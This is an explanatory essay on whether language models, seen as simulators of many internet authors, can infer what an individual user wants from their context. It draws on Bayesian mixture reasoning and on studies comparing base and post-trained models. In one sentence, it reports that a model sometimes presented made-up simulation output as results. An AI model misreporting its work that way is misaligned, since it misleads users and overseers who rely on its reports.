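# Language models as simulators of internet text, and whether user context reveals what a user wants

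## Background: pretraining, simulated authors and the claim about users

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on such models. Developers begin by training a model on an enormous body of human writing, much of it from the public internet. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, proposed that this kind of training produces a simulator, meaning a system that can write as any of the many sorts of people whose text it was trained on. Some people conclude that if a model can write as almost anybody, it should also be able to work out what a particular user wants, given enough information about them.

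The conclusion needs several premises that the simulator view doesn't supply, and they are easier to identify once we understand what the training does.

### Predicting the next token

Models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and the like. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define a language model as a conditional probability distribution,

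P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ),

where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far (the context) and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. In words: given this text, and assuming that it comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet, which tokens are likely to follow, and how likely is each?

During training, the network assigns probabilities to the next token of a real passage, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is −log P, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.69 if the probability was one half and about 2.30 if it was one tenth. Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI alignment, calls this curve fitting, and adds that a curve fitted to the whole internet is more useful than one might expect, because the internet contains so much of what people know and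 how they reason.

A program generates text by repeatedly running the model, drawing one token from its probabilities and appending that token to the context.

Take this passage:

> The new tenants moved in upstairs on Monday. By Wednesday I had

A landlord might continue the passage with "taken two calls about the boiler", the neighbour in the flat below with "bought earplugs", and a writer of ghost stories with "learned that nobody had lived up there since 1974". All of these are grammatical, but the right probabilities for "taken", "bought" and "learned" depend on who is writing, which is unclear from the passage. If the passage appeared under the heading of an advice forum for landlords, the probability of "taken" should go up. A model that uses such clues receives a smaller penalty than one that ignores them. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has built on this point to argue that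 prediction pushes a model to represent the writer as well as the words.

### Base models, assistants and users

This first and broadest phase of training is called pretraining, and a model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. A base model continues documents. If a document ends in a question, the model may continue it with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. *Janus' Simulators* (Alexander, 2023) shows a GPT model of the kind used before ChatGPT mishandling a direct instruction to write a poem about trees.

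Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model using example dialogues, ratings from people or other AI systems, and tasks with checkable answers. Afterwards, the model reliably writes the turns of one character in a dialogue, the Assistant. The public mostly uses post-trained models, but the simulator view grew out of experience with base models, and Shanahan and colleagues explicitly restrict their account to base models. Evidence about base models therefore may not apply to the products people use.

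A persona is a kind of author or character, with typical knowledge, style, beliefs and goals, that a model can represent and write as. The landlord, the neighbour, the ghost-story writer and the Assistant are all personas.

A user's intent is what she wants a request to achieve, including purposes and standards that she leaves unstated. Suppose she asks a model to shorten a letter to her landlord. She may want her deposit back. She may also want to stay on good terms with the landlord, because he is her uncle, and she may dislike letters that sound as though a lawyer wrote them. User context is everything the model receives about her beyond the current request, such as past conversations, stored memories, documents or activity records. An email thread with her uncle would be user context, and it might reveal some of her intent, though perhaps not her dislike of letters that sound like a lawyer's.

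### The simulator and its characters

janus published *Simulators* in September 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay took issue with categories that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and other early writers on AI safety had worked out before there were any systems to apply them to. Alexander gives short definitions of the main ones. An agent has a built-in goal, such as stopping global warming, and pursues it without further human involvement. A genie carries out an order, for instance to write and send an angry letter to the coal industry, and then waits for the next. An oracle answers questions.

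The GPT models of 2022 fitted these categories badly. A model could produce a smuggler's careful plans, which looks like agency, but with a different prompt it would produce the plans of the customs officer who catches him, so neither goal belonged to the model. The poem about trees shows that it was not much of a genie either. Nor did it behave like an oracle, which would give its best answer the first time. janus relayed the story of a user who got a poor answer to a question, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. Training rewards a model for matching what people write, and people are often wrong, so a model that produced only truths would predict much of the internet badly.

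janus's alternative was to separate the model from the characters in its output. The model is the simulator, and the characters are simulacra. The comparison is with physics: the same laws govern a falling stone and a scheming politician, and nobody concludes that the laws are scheming. In the same way a simulated character can have beliefs and aims while the network that generates the character's words has none of them. It also becomes a little odd to ask whether the model knows some fact, since one character may state it correctly and another get it wrong.

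A corollary, which janus called the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any objectives. Writing convincingly as a miser doesn't give a model the miser's interest in money. Likewise, the ability to write perfectly as a given user would not by itself make a model work on that user's behalf, so its helpfulness would have to come from something else.

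Alexander at first assumed that ChatGPT had stopped being a simulator and become a decent oracle or genie. He changed his mind after reading another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, who described ChatGPT as a GPT model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. On this reading, post-training with human ratings had narrowed the range of characters to one. The later persona selection model develops this idea. The Assistant's friendly remarks about itself would then be part of the simulation, just as a simulated Darth Vader's threats would be. Alexander presented this as an interpretation and offered no experiment to distinguish it from his earlier view.

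Shanahan and colleagues restated this view in an academic paper in May 2023. They cite janus and adopt the vocabulary of simulacra, so their paper is not independent support for it. In their account, a dialogue agent role-plays. The developers' hidden opening text describes a character, the model continues in the manner of that character, and the conversation extends or overwrites the description as it goes. A user can therefore steer the model, deliberately or not, into a role that its designers never intended.

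Shanahan and colleagues add that the model does not settle on one character in advance, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a dialogue agent just generates each answer to be consistent with the answers already given, without picking an object first. If the agent is asked to name the object at the end and the reply is then regenerated, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits every answer. They call the set of objects still possible a superposition, and they think of characters in the same way, as a distribution that narrows as the conversation proceeds. They concede that a hidden note naming the object would be enough to remove the effect. Many current assistants write hidden reasoning before they reply, so the demonstration applies most clearly to the systems of 2023. Shanahan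 and colleagues use these terms to describe behaviour, and they decline to say whether the network contains any explicit representation of the characters.

### The objection to the word

Not everyone accepted the simulator framing. A comment under the forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* records two dissents. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where janus published the essay, held that "the core thesis is wrong". The alignment researcher Alex Turner doubted that it was useful to think of language models as simulating things, though he credited the essay with pointing out that earlier speculation had missed a lot.

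Habryka saw no reason to think that a language model predicts text by simulating the writer or the writer's world, in the way that a weather simulator holds a state of the atmosphere and repeatedly applies a rule to get the state a moment later. In some cases, he argued, it could not. Drawing on an argument of Yudkowsky's, he gave the example of text that lists a number followed by its prime factors. Someone who writes "8633 = 89 × 97" may have started with 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that has seen only "8633 =" must find the factors, which is harder, and repeating the writer's steps would not help. On this view, much of what a model does to predict the next token is ordinary problem-solving.

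Davis replied by giving up the word "simulator". He agreed that language models are predictors and that they probably do not work by running a simulation forward in time, but he wanted to keep the distinction between the Assistant, which is a character, and "the AI itself". Other defenders said that the text is what moves forward in time, with the document so far as the state and the model as the rule for extending it. Habryka answered that by this definition nearly any system that runs step by step is a simulator, including the game-playing program AlphaZero, so one can predict very little from the label. The best response was that a language model trained on prediction adjusts its continuation to whoever seems to have written the beginning, while AlphaZero does not. Given the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero would not continue in Carlsen's style, because its training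 pushes it towards winning moves whoever began the game.

The thin reading still holds after this exchange. On this reading, context changes whose text the model produces, which is the point a claim about users depends on most. But the reading doesn't imply that the model reproduces the causes of that text. A model may continue a person's letters very plausibly without reproducing the considerations that led the person to write them, including their intent.

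### From many authors to one user

The claim about users is a chain of four steps:

1. Broad text teaches many personas. By learning to predict the writing of many kinds of people, a model acquires the ability to write as each kind.
2. Context selects among them. The text so far makes some personas likely and others unlikely, as the landlords' forum does for the passage about the tenants.
3. Enough context selects this user. With sufficient emails, chats and records, the model narrows from a kind of person (a tenant in dispute with a relative, say) to the individual.
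4. Knowing this user reveals what they want. A model that has the individual right can read off the intent behind a request, down to the dislike of lawyerly letters.

The strong version of the claim is that the four-step chain works reliably, which requires each step to be very reliable. If each step held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

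When janus and Shanahan's group describe context as selecting a character, they mean the character whose words the model writes next. In an assistant, that character is the Assistant, not the user. A base model has to predict both sides of a transcript, so it has some reason to represent both speakers. For a post-trained model, the user matters to the extent that facts about the user change what the Assistant should write. That may well be enough for the model to represent the user, but this is a separate assumption that success at playing a character does not establish.

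People tend to assert this chain of claims in pieces. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) bluntly states the first two steps, that pretraining gives the model every possible simulacrum and that a role-play prompt makes it favour those that suit the task. The strongest claim about individuals came from janus, who wrote that if prediction error kept falling towards its limit, one could set up a model to produce interactive versions of any real person in the training data, and even of people who merely could have been in it. That is a conjecture about a limit that no existing model has reached.

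Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the most prominent remark about user context at an investors' event in May 2025. According to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), an audience member asked whether customising models for particular applications was a stopgap. Altman described an ideal, "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context", into which a person would put their whole life: every conversation, every book and email they had read, everything they had looked at, plus data from other sources. The model would never be retrained, but would reason across all of this material, which would keep growing as the person lived. He said, "We can't get there today", and called everything else a compromise on the ideal.

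Altman's answer was about reasoning over a person's records and made no claim about what the person wants, though reports of it can make it sound like a promise that the model will know. He came closer to that claim earlier in the session, when he spoke of a personalised AI "that knows you" and that knows what you want to share with other services. His ideal also draws little on the simulator view. The model he imagined is tiny, so it would rely mostly on the user's records rather than on a large stock of personas learned in pretraining. He and janus both expect a great deal from context, but for different reasons. Evidence that a model can play many characters would do little to show that Altman's small reasoner could find the right email among a trillion tokens.

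## How predicting text leads a model to infer the writer

The first two steps of the chain are that a model learns many personas from broad text and that context selects among them. Probability theory explains why to expect both. It also shows that there is a limit to what any reader, human or machine, can learn about a writer from text.

### The mixture formula

Let c stand for the text so far. Let z stand for whatever about the writer affects the words without appearing on the page, such as beliefs, goals and style, and suppose for simplicity that z can take only a limited number of values. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability that the writer is of type z and that a given token comes next is

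P(next, z | c) = P(next | c, z) × P(z | c).

Only one type of writer produced the text, so adding this up over all the types gives the total probability of the token:

P(next | c) = Σ P(next | c, z) × P(z | c), where the sum runs over z.

The probability of the next token is the average of the probabilities that each type of writer would write it, with more weight given to the types that are more likely to have written the text so far. Statisticians call a distribution of this form a mixture.

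The weights come from Bayes' rule. The probability of z and c together equals P(z | c) × P(c), and it also equals P(c | z) × P(z). Setting these equal and dividing by P(c) gives

P(z | c) = P(c | z) × P(z) / P(c).

P(z | c) is proportional to P(c | z) × P(z), because P(c) is the same for every type of writer and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prior, P(z), is the probability of each type before reading the text. The likelihood, P(c | z), is the probability that that type of writer would produce this text. The posterior, P(z | c), is the probability of each type after reading the text.

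*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the mixture formula to describe what a base model learns, with z covering a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals.

### Why training pushes a model towards it

The training penalty, −log P, connects this formula to a neural network. Averaged over the corpus, the penalty equals the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the corpus, and it is zero only when they match. Training can reduce only the divergence. Many writers produced the corpus, so its probabilities obey the mixture formula, and a model that matched them perfectly would make the same predictions as a reader who had computed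 the full sum in that formula.

A toy corpus shows how inferring the writer improves prediction. Suppose half the writers are British and choose "flat" over "apartment" 90% of the time, while the other half are American and do the reverse. A model that ignores the writer gives each word a probability of one half, for an average penalty of 0.69. If "flat" has already appeared once in the document, the writer is British with probability 0.9, and the probability of "flat" the next time is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that predicts this has an average penalty of 0.47. After many mentions, the nationality is practically certain and the penalty settles at about 0.33. The model can achieve this without nationality labels by using earlier words to predict later ones, which in this corpus amounts to guessing the writer's nationality.

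A model could match the mixture's predictions without containing anything that resembles a list of writers with weights attached. Training also doesn't reward it for distinguishing a British landlord from a British tenant if both choose the words in the same proportions. The argument concerns base models. Kang and colleagues argue that in an assistant, the personality behind the output hardly depends on context any more, because post-training aims at one consistent voice, and that context affects only things like goals.

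### An example: who wants the summary?

A user pastes a scientific paper into a chat and asks for a summary. A specialist would want the results and their weaknesses, a student would want an explanation, and a journalist would want the newsworthy findings. Suppose the prior probability that the user is a specialist is 0.2, a student 0.5, and a journalist 0.3.

The user then mentions "our ablation". An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much that part mattered, and specialists are the most likely to have run one. If a specialist would use the phrase with probability 0.30, a student with probability 0.05 and a journalist with probability 0.01, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.060, 0.025 and 0.003. Dividing each by their total, 0.088, gives the posteriors. Next the user writes "my supervisor asked", which a student is much more likely to write,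 and the calculation repeats with the posteriors as the new priors.

| | Specialist | Student | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of "our ablation" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Posterior after "our ablation" | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood of "my supervisor asked" | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Posterior after both phrases | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.005 |

The mixture formula turns these weights into a prediction. If a specialist would next ask about the results table with probability 0.6, a student with 0.2 and a journalist with 0.05, the overall probability is 0.24 at the start, 0.47 after "our ablation" and 0.28 after both phrases. The prediction can average over the three readers, but a summary has to be written for a particular reader. If the assistant writes for the most probable one, it will choose the wrong reader about a fifth of the time, even though its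 inference was correct.

The calculation assumes that the two phrases are independent given the type of writer, meaning that a student who has written "our ablation" is no more likely than any other student to write "my supervisor asked". This is probably false, since a student who has run an ablation is likely to be a doctoral student, and doctoral students have supervisors. The exact rule uses the probability of the second phrase given both the type of writer and the first phrase. Ignoring the dependence usually produces overconfidence, for example by treating a user's mentions of a supervisor in ten messages as ten separate pieces of evidence.

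### When more context does not help

For two types of writer, it is easier to see what evidence does by taking the ratio of their posteriors (the odds) and then the logarithm. Multiplication becomes addition:

log [P(student | c) / P(specialist | c)] = log [P(student) / P(specialist)] + Σ log [P(eᵢ | student) / P(eᵢ | specialist)],

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the pieces of evidence. In the example the sum is 0.92 − 1.79 + 2.30 = 1.43, or odds of about 4.2 to 1 on the student.

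Suppose a supervisor asks two students to look at the paper. One wants to understand it before a meeting, and the other wants a paragraph to paste into a literature review. Both would paste in the same paper, mention the same supervisor and worry about the same deadline. Each of these details is equally likely under either intent, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the logarithm of that ratio is 0. Adding more such messages therefore leaves the odds between the two intents unchanged.

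Weak evidence, by contrast, accumulates. If one student were 5% more likely than the other to write each message, a hundred independent messages would multiply the odds by more than 130. Length is therefore a poor guide to how much a user's history reveals about intent, which depends on whether people with different intents would have left different histories. Some differences in what people want may not affect their behaviour at all, and a later section covers this harder problem.

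When the evidence fits two intents equally well, their relative probability depends only on the prior. A base model's priors reflect who wrote its training text, and those writers may differ a good deal from the people who use an assistant. Specialists probably write far more about scientific papers on the public internet than students do. With priors of 0.6 for a specialist, 0.1 for a student and 0.3 for a journalist, the same two phrases give probabilities of 0.78 for the specialist and 0.22 for the student, reversing the earlier conclusion. Further evidence can correct this. One more phrase that favors the student as strongly as "my supervisor asked" would make the student nearly three times as likely as the specialist. Post-training on dialogues with users may also correct the prior, though the formula doesn't guarantee this.

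The model takes much longer to recover if it gives the true explanation almost no probability. Suppose the user is a patent lawyer looking for grounds to challenge a competitor's claim, and the model's prior for that is one in a million. Even after six independent remarks, each ten times likelier from the lawyer than from a student, the lawyer would be only about twice as probable as the student. If the prior were zero, no amount of evidence could raise it. Meanwhile, the weights on the other types still add up to about 1, so the model can be very confident that the user is a student.

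### Tests on small models

The formula predicts that a model trained on unlabelled text by different authors should learn to represent who wrote a given text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with an imaginary encyclopaedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 single-author articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them.

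Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, and only an O-type author could have written the rest. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. An ideal Bayesian reader who had seen five propositions would do about as well. If the two sets of beliefs are the same size and don't overlap, an O-type author's first five propositions all come from the same set one time in sixteen. The reader would misjudge only those articles, and so would be right 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time, so the representation did affect what the network wrote.

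Andreas makes a more cautious claim about real language models, which is that they *sometimes* infer approximate and partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then shape the text. His best evidence from natural text is an experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and setting that unit by hand controlled the tone of generated reviews. However, this is about the easiest intention to recover from text, because reviewers mean to convey their opinion. Andreas also acknowledges failures, quoting text from a GPT-3 model in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, but then remembers her mother always making it for her.

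A model can infer a task in the same way. Given a prompt that pairs Einstein with German and Gandhi with Indian and then names Marie Curie, GPT-3 answers "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) explains it with a hidden "concept" that runs through each training document, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A model has to infer the concept to continue the document, and it makes the same kind of inference from a prompt full of examples.

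They proved a version of this for artificial documents. A hidden Markov model (a random process whose unseen state governs each token) generates each document, and the concept determines how the state changes. As the number of examples grows, the model's best guess becomes as accurate as possible, provided that the true concept θ* is distinguishable from every rival θ:

Σ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε, where the sum runs over the tokens j of an example.

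The left side is the information one example provides for distinguishing the true concept from a rival. The right side allows for the unnatural jumps between examples, as real biographies do not go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". If a rival concept predicts the same tokens as the true one, as with the two students, the left side is zero and the condition fails, however many examples there are. Xie and colleagues show that the model's prediction error can still become small in such cases as the examples get longer, since concepts that are hard to distinguish produce similar outputs. This doesn't help with inferring intent, because if both students would send the same next message, a model can predict it without knowing which of them is writing.

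Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, or random transitions in place of concepts. It also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training, the situation illustrated by the patent lawyer example. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points in many cases, whereas a reader who treated them as independent evidence would have given the same answer in any order.

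A philosophy paper, *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), rightly cautions that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. But it accepts controlled tests, including recent comparisons of small Transformers with exact Bayesian answers, as good evidence that a trained network can approximate Bayesian prediction.

### Groups of writers and the truth

If models sort writers into groups, they should apply what they learn about a group to topics on which they have seen only some of its members write. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* to explain why models often seem to represent whether a statement is true, although nobody labels the statements in their training text as true or false. They hypothesized that reliable sources resemble one another in style and in what they assert, so a model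 can learn a truthful persona that spans many topics.

They tested it on Alpaca, a model post-trained to follow instructions, with questions that invite popular misconceptions. A classifier that saw only the model's internal state while it processed the question could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether the coming answer would be true. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Human raters found the same pattern, with lower percentages. Facts learned from one set of questions could not have answered the other, so a general shift towards one kind of writer is a reasonable explanation. A simpler explanation is that "no" is often the right answer to these questions. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the share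 only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful fine-tuning still clearly lowered it.

The synthetic test is more convincing about the role of groups. Joshi and colleagues trained a small Transformer on equations by different "agents", where each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. Four of the agents never used the fourth operator during training. When the other agents included a consistently truthful group, the model applied the operator's true meaning for the most truthful of these four. Without such a group, it applied the false meaning for that same agent, because the most similar of the other agents used the false meaning for that operator. The agent's name preceded every equation, so the experiment does not show that the model can identify an author from prose. It does suggest that when a user differs from other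 people in some relevant respect, the model assumes the user shares the habits of the most similar people.

### Do real models update by Bayes' rule?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a consequence of Bayesian updating that can be checked without examining a model's internals. When the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin, a Bayesian's prediction for the next toss must equal the prediction for any later toss. The martingale property requires that a model's prediction stay the same, on average, after it generates imaginary tosses and adds them to its prompt, because those tosses provide no new data.

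Most of the models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they were given 50 coin tosses and generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures became more frequent when they generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the range, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on invented medical records written in words. For two of the models, uncertainty also shrank too slowly as the data grew. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but strictly, they tested whether the models treat the order of the data as meaningless. A model could update correctly under the assumption that order matters, as it does in almost all prose, and still fail. Even if that explains the results, it would be a problem when the data is a user's history, because the order in which someone happens to mention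 two unrelated facts shouldn't change what an assistant concludes from them.

Later work gives a more mixed picture. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares base models from five families and reports that the larger and more capable ones come closer to updating as the theorem requires. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted the log-odds equation itself to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled the prompt with up to 128 exchanges in which the Assistant answers as, for instance, a narcissist would, and measured how probable an in-character answer to the next question became. The log odds followed

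b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the prior term, N the number of examples and γ a constant. With a further term for direct interventions on the network's activations, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data held back from the fitting. Independent evidence would give α = 0, so that every example counted in full. The fitted curves grow more slowly than that. If α were 0.5, a hundred examples would count for as much as ten independent ones. Some discounting is sensible when the examples are all of a kind. The equation also describes averages over many prompts better than it describes single responses, and what it tracks is the character the model plays, which is a different matter from its estimate of the user.

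The closest test of inference about a user is in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and then learns which one a simulated user preferred. The model has to infer the fixed weights the user gives these four features. The unmodified Gemma-2 9B model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about one time in three, which is chance. Fine-tuning on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong, raised it to 84%. Tsvilodub and colleagues could decode estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models but found almost none in the original. So pretraining on a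 broad corpus had not by itself given this model a working ability to infer preferences from choices, though a modest amount of suitable training could.

Gemma had to answer without reasoning first, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) shows that this can greatly affect how accurately a model updates its probabilities. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of protein with hidden attributes. They told the models the prior for each class, how the attributes vary within a class and how they affect experimental results. The models had to work out how probable each result was for each class and give the posterior as results came in. Without reasoning, their updates were far off even when an exact formula existed. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. On a harder version with no exact formula,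 Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and sometimes reported made-up output. Once it could execute code, it wrote the simulation and matched the Bayesian benchmark. The models did much worse at staying consistent across conversations. When they were asked about related events in separate chats, their stated probabilities contradicted one another in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule tested. Asking in a single chat removed most of the contradictions.

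These tests contradict the claim that pretraining alone makes language models Bayesian readers. It is still reasonable to expect that context will usually move a model towards the personas that fit it, and that a model with time to reason can combine stated probabilities well. Uninformative evidence and missing explanations would limit even a perfect Bayesian, so better updating will not remove those limits.

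An assistant also has to estimate the underlying probabilities, which Filbry and colleagues supplied for their proteins. In the paper-summary example, the model would have to judge how often specialists write "my supervisor asked". If it estimates 0.10 instead of the table's 0.02, because junior researchers have supervisors too, correct arithmetic gives a probability of 0.54 for the specialist and 0.45 for the student.

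## How closely models match the people in their training text, before and after post-training

An assistant's estimate of how often specialists mention a supervisor starts from what specialists and everyone else have written online. If pretraining works as the mixture formula suggests, a base model should estimate such frequencies well, and the messages it writes in the role of a user should resemble real users' messages. Kang and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with post-trained versions of the same models.

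### The Berkeley comparison

They used five collections of English conversations. One contains Reddit threads, and two (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M) contain people's chats with AI systems. In the other two, people talk to each other to get something done. In MultiWOZ they look for restaurants and sights in Cambridge, and in DialOp they plan an outing around a private list of preferences.

At chosen points in these conversations, the researchers removed a person's next message and had each model write eight replacements. They used 1,024 points from each of the first three collections, 807 from MultiWOZ and 306 from DialOp. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 24 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues name seven pairs of base and post-trained models and give full results for six. Each base model received only a transcript ending with the label of the person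 about to speak. Each post-trained model received the transcript with an instruction to continue as the user.

One of the measures Kang and colleagues used is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average training penalty, −log P, over the tokens of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. They calculated the perplexity of the real messages and of the messages the model had written. If a model's probabilities matched those of people, the two figures would be about equal, because both sets of messages would be samples from the same distribution.

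On Reddit, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on human messages and 16.5 on its own. After post-training, the figures were 32.2 and 2.8, so the model predicted its own messages much better and people's much worse. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model changed far less: its perplexity rose from 10.7 to 13.4 on human messages and fell from 17.2 to 10.4 on its own. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as close to parity. That description is less accurate for the two collections of AI chats, where the base models' own messages had roughly twice the perplexity of the human ones.

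The other main measure, MAUVE, compares the whole set of human messages with the whole set of generated ones. A separate model converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and a clustering algorithm groups these lists into bins. The score is higher when the two sets are spread across the bins more similarly. It falls if a model seldom writes the kinds of messages that people write, or if it writes kinds that people seldom do, so a model can't score well by repeating one very human-sounding message. A score of 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable.

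| Collection | MAUVE, base models | MAUVE, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

Kang and colleagues emphasise that the base models with more than 10 billion parameters all scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the first three collections. The low base scores on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are both from Llama-3.1-8B. The base models did much worse on the two task collections, where people had definite goals, even though the prompts listed those goals. The goals may not be the reason, since these samples are also smaller and the conversations more specialised. On MultiWOZ, one of the task collections, both Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher after post-training than before.

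A high MAUVE score is also weak evidence that a model can predict what a particular person will write, because the score doesn't depend on which message belongs to which conversation. Shuffling all the real messages among the conversations would leave the score close to 1, even though nearly every message would be out of place. In one WildChat conversation, a person who had just asked whether the system was ChatGPT 4 then wrote "What version are you". The base Mistral model wrote "How can we make you the me?", which would not look odd in a large collection of real chats but doesn't help predict what this person would ask.

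Perplexity does take the conversation into account. By that measure, the base model predicted the human messages better in all six pairs and all five collections, so base models' advantage isn't limited to matching the overall mix of messages.

### What changes after post-training

The DialOp conversations show the difference in behaviour most clearly. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted how many of their assigned preferences the planners voiced in each message. People voiced 0.9 on average, base models between 0.9 and 1.2, and post-trained models between 2.8 and 6.6. In one conversation, the person's list included outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other party opened by asking how they were. The person wrote "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." and the base model wrote much the same. The post-trained model went straight on to ask for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

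Part of the gap comes from how preferences are counted, because post-trained models tend to repeat the list's wording, which an annotator easily recognises, while base models paraphrase. Even so, the example shows why post-trained models are a poor guide to how people reveal what they want. Someone with ten preferences may mention one in the first few messages, and an assistant tested on simulated users who state several at once gets little practice at noticing what is missing.

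Post-trained models also produce less varied text. For each set of eight continuations, Kang and colleagues computed a Vendi score, which estimates how many of the eight are distinct in meaning. On Reddit, the base models averaged 6.2 to 6.5 and the post-trained models 3.3 to 5.1. This is partly deliberate, because developers want an assistant to give similar answers to the same question. Training that rewards the best-rated reply moves probability away from the others, including many that a real person might have written.

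Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, found a similar narrowing in the grammar of longer texts. They gave post-trained models the opening of a Wikipedia or news article, or the title of a thread from a forum for simple explanations, and had the models write the rest. The average sentence length was close to that of the originals. But the Llama models' output varied less than the human text in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five measures of readability and grammatical complexity across three kinds of text. The most complex human sentences often had no counterpart in the models' output. The study compared post-trained models with people, not with the base versions of those models, so it can't show that post-training caused the narrowing.

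The largest comparison covers people's choices as well as their wording. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and measured the probability that models gave to each response. Base models of up to 72 billion parameters predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training. But within the Qwen family, the gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

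Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models' best guesses about people's choices less accurate, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain why post-trained models match people less closely. If 70% of people choose an option and a model gives it a probability of 99%, the model scores very badly on the other 30%, but its best guess is still right. The largest losses were in reasoning and language experiments. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites what a base model has learned about predicting ordinary human errors.

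Post-training does not always have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices in experiments, and it predicted people better than its base model did on tasks it had not been trained on. The damage therefore comes from what developers usually train for.

In the same study, telling a model about the participant made almost no difference to its predictions. Binz and colleagues put the person's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers before the transcript when available, and the effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. This is much less information than a digital twin is built from, but the result suggests that a model that matches a population well may not match its individual members well.

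### Tandem models

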